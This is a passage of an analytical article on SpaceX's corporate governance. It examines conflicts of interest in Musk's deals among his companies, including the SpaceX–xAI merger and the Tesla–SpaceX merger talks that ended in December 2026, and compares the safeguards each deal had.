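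SpaceX's charter also lets Musk own businesses that compete with it, so he could found another AI company and later offer to sell it to SpaceX. The audit committee would have to review the deal, but Musk has enough votes to replace the directors who sit on it.

### Do investors knowingly accept this?

Defenders of these arrangements usually say that people who invest with Musk know what they are getting. Law360 (2026) reported that in November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him worth an estimated $1 trillion, against the advice of the leading firms that advise shareholders on voting. The day after the xAI merger was announced, Axios quoted an investor who said that people would have preferred a simple SpaceX listing but "mostly trust" Musk.

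SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has taken a similar view. In *Public Company, Private Control*, Epstein summarizes Uyeda's message as telling people who dislike SpaceX's governance not to buy the shares.

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) accept that many investors regard Musk's freedom from constraints as an advantage, but argue that even his strongest admirers should worry about it. They seem to be right about conflicts of interest. Someone can believe that Musk is the best person to run SpaceX and still doubt that he should set the price when SpaceX buys a company from him. His talent may make SpaceX more valuable, but it doesn't ensure that the other shareholders get their share of the gain.

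In *Controllers Unbound* (2026), Bebchuk and Kastiel identify six ways looser rules, including SB 21, let controlling shareholders benefit themselves. They expect public investors to lose more than the controlling shareholders gain. Fisch (2026), another law professor, agreed in comments on the paper that controlled companies have become more important in the American economy.

The argument that investors can stay away is also weaker for SpaceX than for most companies. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index had to buy its shares, so many people own some without having chosen to. The argument is weaker still for those who already owned SpaceX shares in January 2026. They had invested in a rocket and satellite company, and within a weekend their stake in it shrank by a fifth and they gained a stake in xAI. But they had bought shares in a company that Musk already controlled, and most could probably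 have found a buyer at a good price before the merger.

### The Tesla–SpaceX talks

On 20 October 2026 Musk told investors that combining SpaceX and Tesla was "a good idea" and that both boards had formed special committees to consider it. *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was on neither committee because of his conflict of interest. TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026) reports that five directors in all handled the terms and hoped to complete a deal by the end of the year. Shortly before the talks ended, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the two boards were making good progress.

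On 7 December both companies announced that the talks had ended. Tesla named valuation as one of the disagreements, and SpaceX cited "price and other terms", according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). Both committees dissolved. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, called the outcome shocking because many people had long considered a merger inevitable.

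Musk's financial conflict was clearer in the Tesla talks than in the xAI merger. He owned about 45 percent of SpaceX and 20 percent of Tesla. If the terms had shifted $100 billion from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he would have gained $45 billion through SpaceX and lost $20 billion through Tesla, a net gain of $25 billion. Merging the two companies would probably also have increased his control over Tesla, where every share has one vote.

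Tesla's shareholders had the power to stop a bad deal. Approval required a majority of all Tesla's shares, not just those voted, so unvoted shares would have counted against the merger. If Musk's 20 percent counted in favor, he would have needed another 30 percent of all shares from other shareholders. If holders of 60 percent of the other shares had voted, almost two-thirds of those votes would have had to support him. Musk called this "quite a high hurdle".

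On the last trading day before the announcement, SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion. An exchange at market prices would have given Tesla's shareholders about 47.5 percent of the combined company, but they would probably have expected more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Tesla's shares rose nearly 14 percent after Musk confirmed the talks, while SpaceX's fell about 6 percent. Dan Ives, an analyst who had expected a deal, thought Tesla's shareholders would need more than $475 a share and that SpaceX's board could not agree to that.

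The talks influenced market prices too. When the talks ended, Tesla's shares fell more than 11 percent in morning trading, a loss of roughly $180 billion in market value. Investors had evidently been paying extra in the hope of a generous offer, which made it harder for the committees to use the share price as a neutral starting point.

Musk's larger deals among his own companies have had very different safeguards.

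| Deal | Who handled the terms | Outside evidence on price | Vote by other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla buys SolarCity, 2016 | Tesla's board, with Musk too involved, according to the judge | Listed shares and an investment bank | Yes, limited to unconflicted shareholders |
| xAI buys X, 2025 | Musk controlled both sides | Recent private share sales; one bank advised both companies | Musk did not ask for approval, according to an xAI investor |
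| SpaceX buys xAI, 2026 | Musk for xAI; SpaceX's board, including Musk | xAI's January funding round | None limited to unconflicted shareholders |
| Tesla and SpaceX, 2026 | Two committees without Musk | Listed shares and outside advisers | Required at Tesla, but the talks ended first |

The failed Tesla talks are good evidence that separate negotiators can affect the outcome. Musk wanted a merger and could easily have outvoted SpaceX's other shareholders, yet he did not get one. The committees may not be the only reason, since they also had to find a price that Tesla's shareholders would approve. Requiring their approval was also a safeguard, and the xAI merger had no equivalent.

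SpaceX did not necessarily overpay for xAI. A committee representing SpaceX might have accepted the same price in January, because it was slightly better for SpaceX than the latest private share sales implied. A committee representing xAI might have asked for more. But a SpaceX committee could also have cited the banks' higher estimates of SpaceX's value in a public listing. Using those estimates would have cut the stake of xAI's owners by about $75 billion at the merger's valuation. There is no sign that anyone without a stake in xAI had the job of negotiating over that difference.
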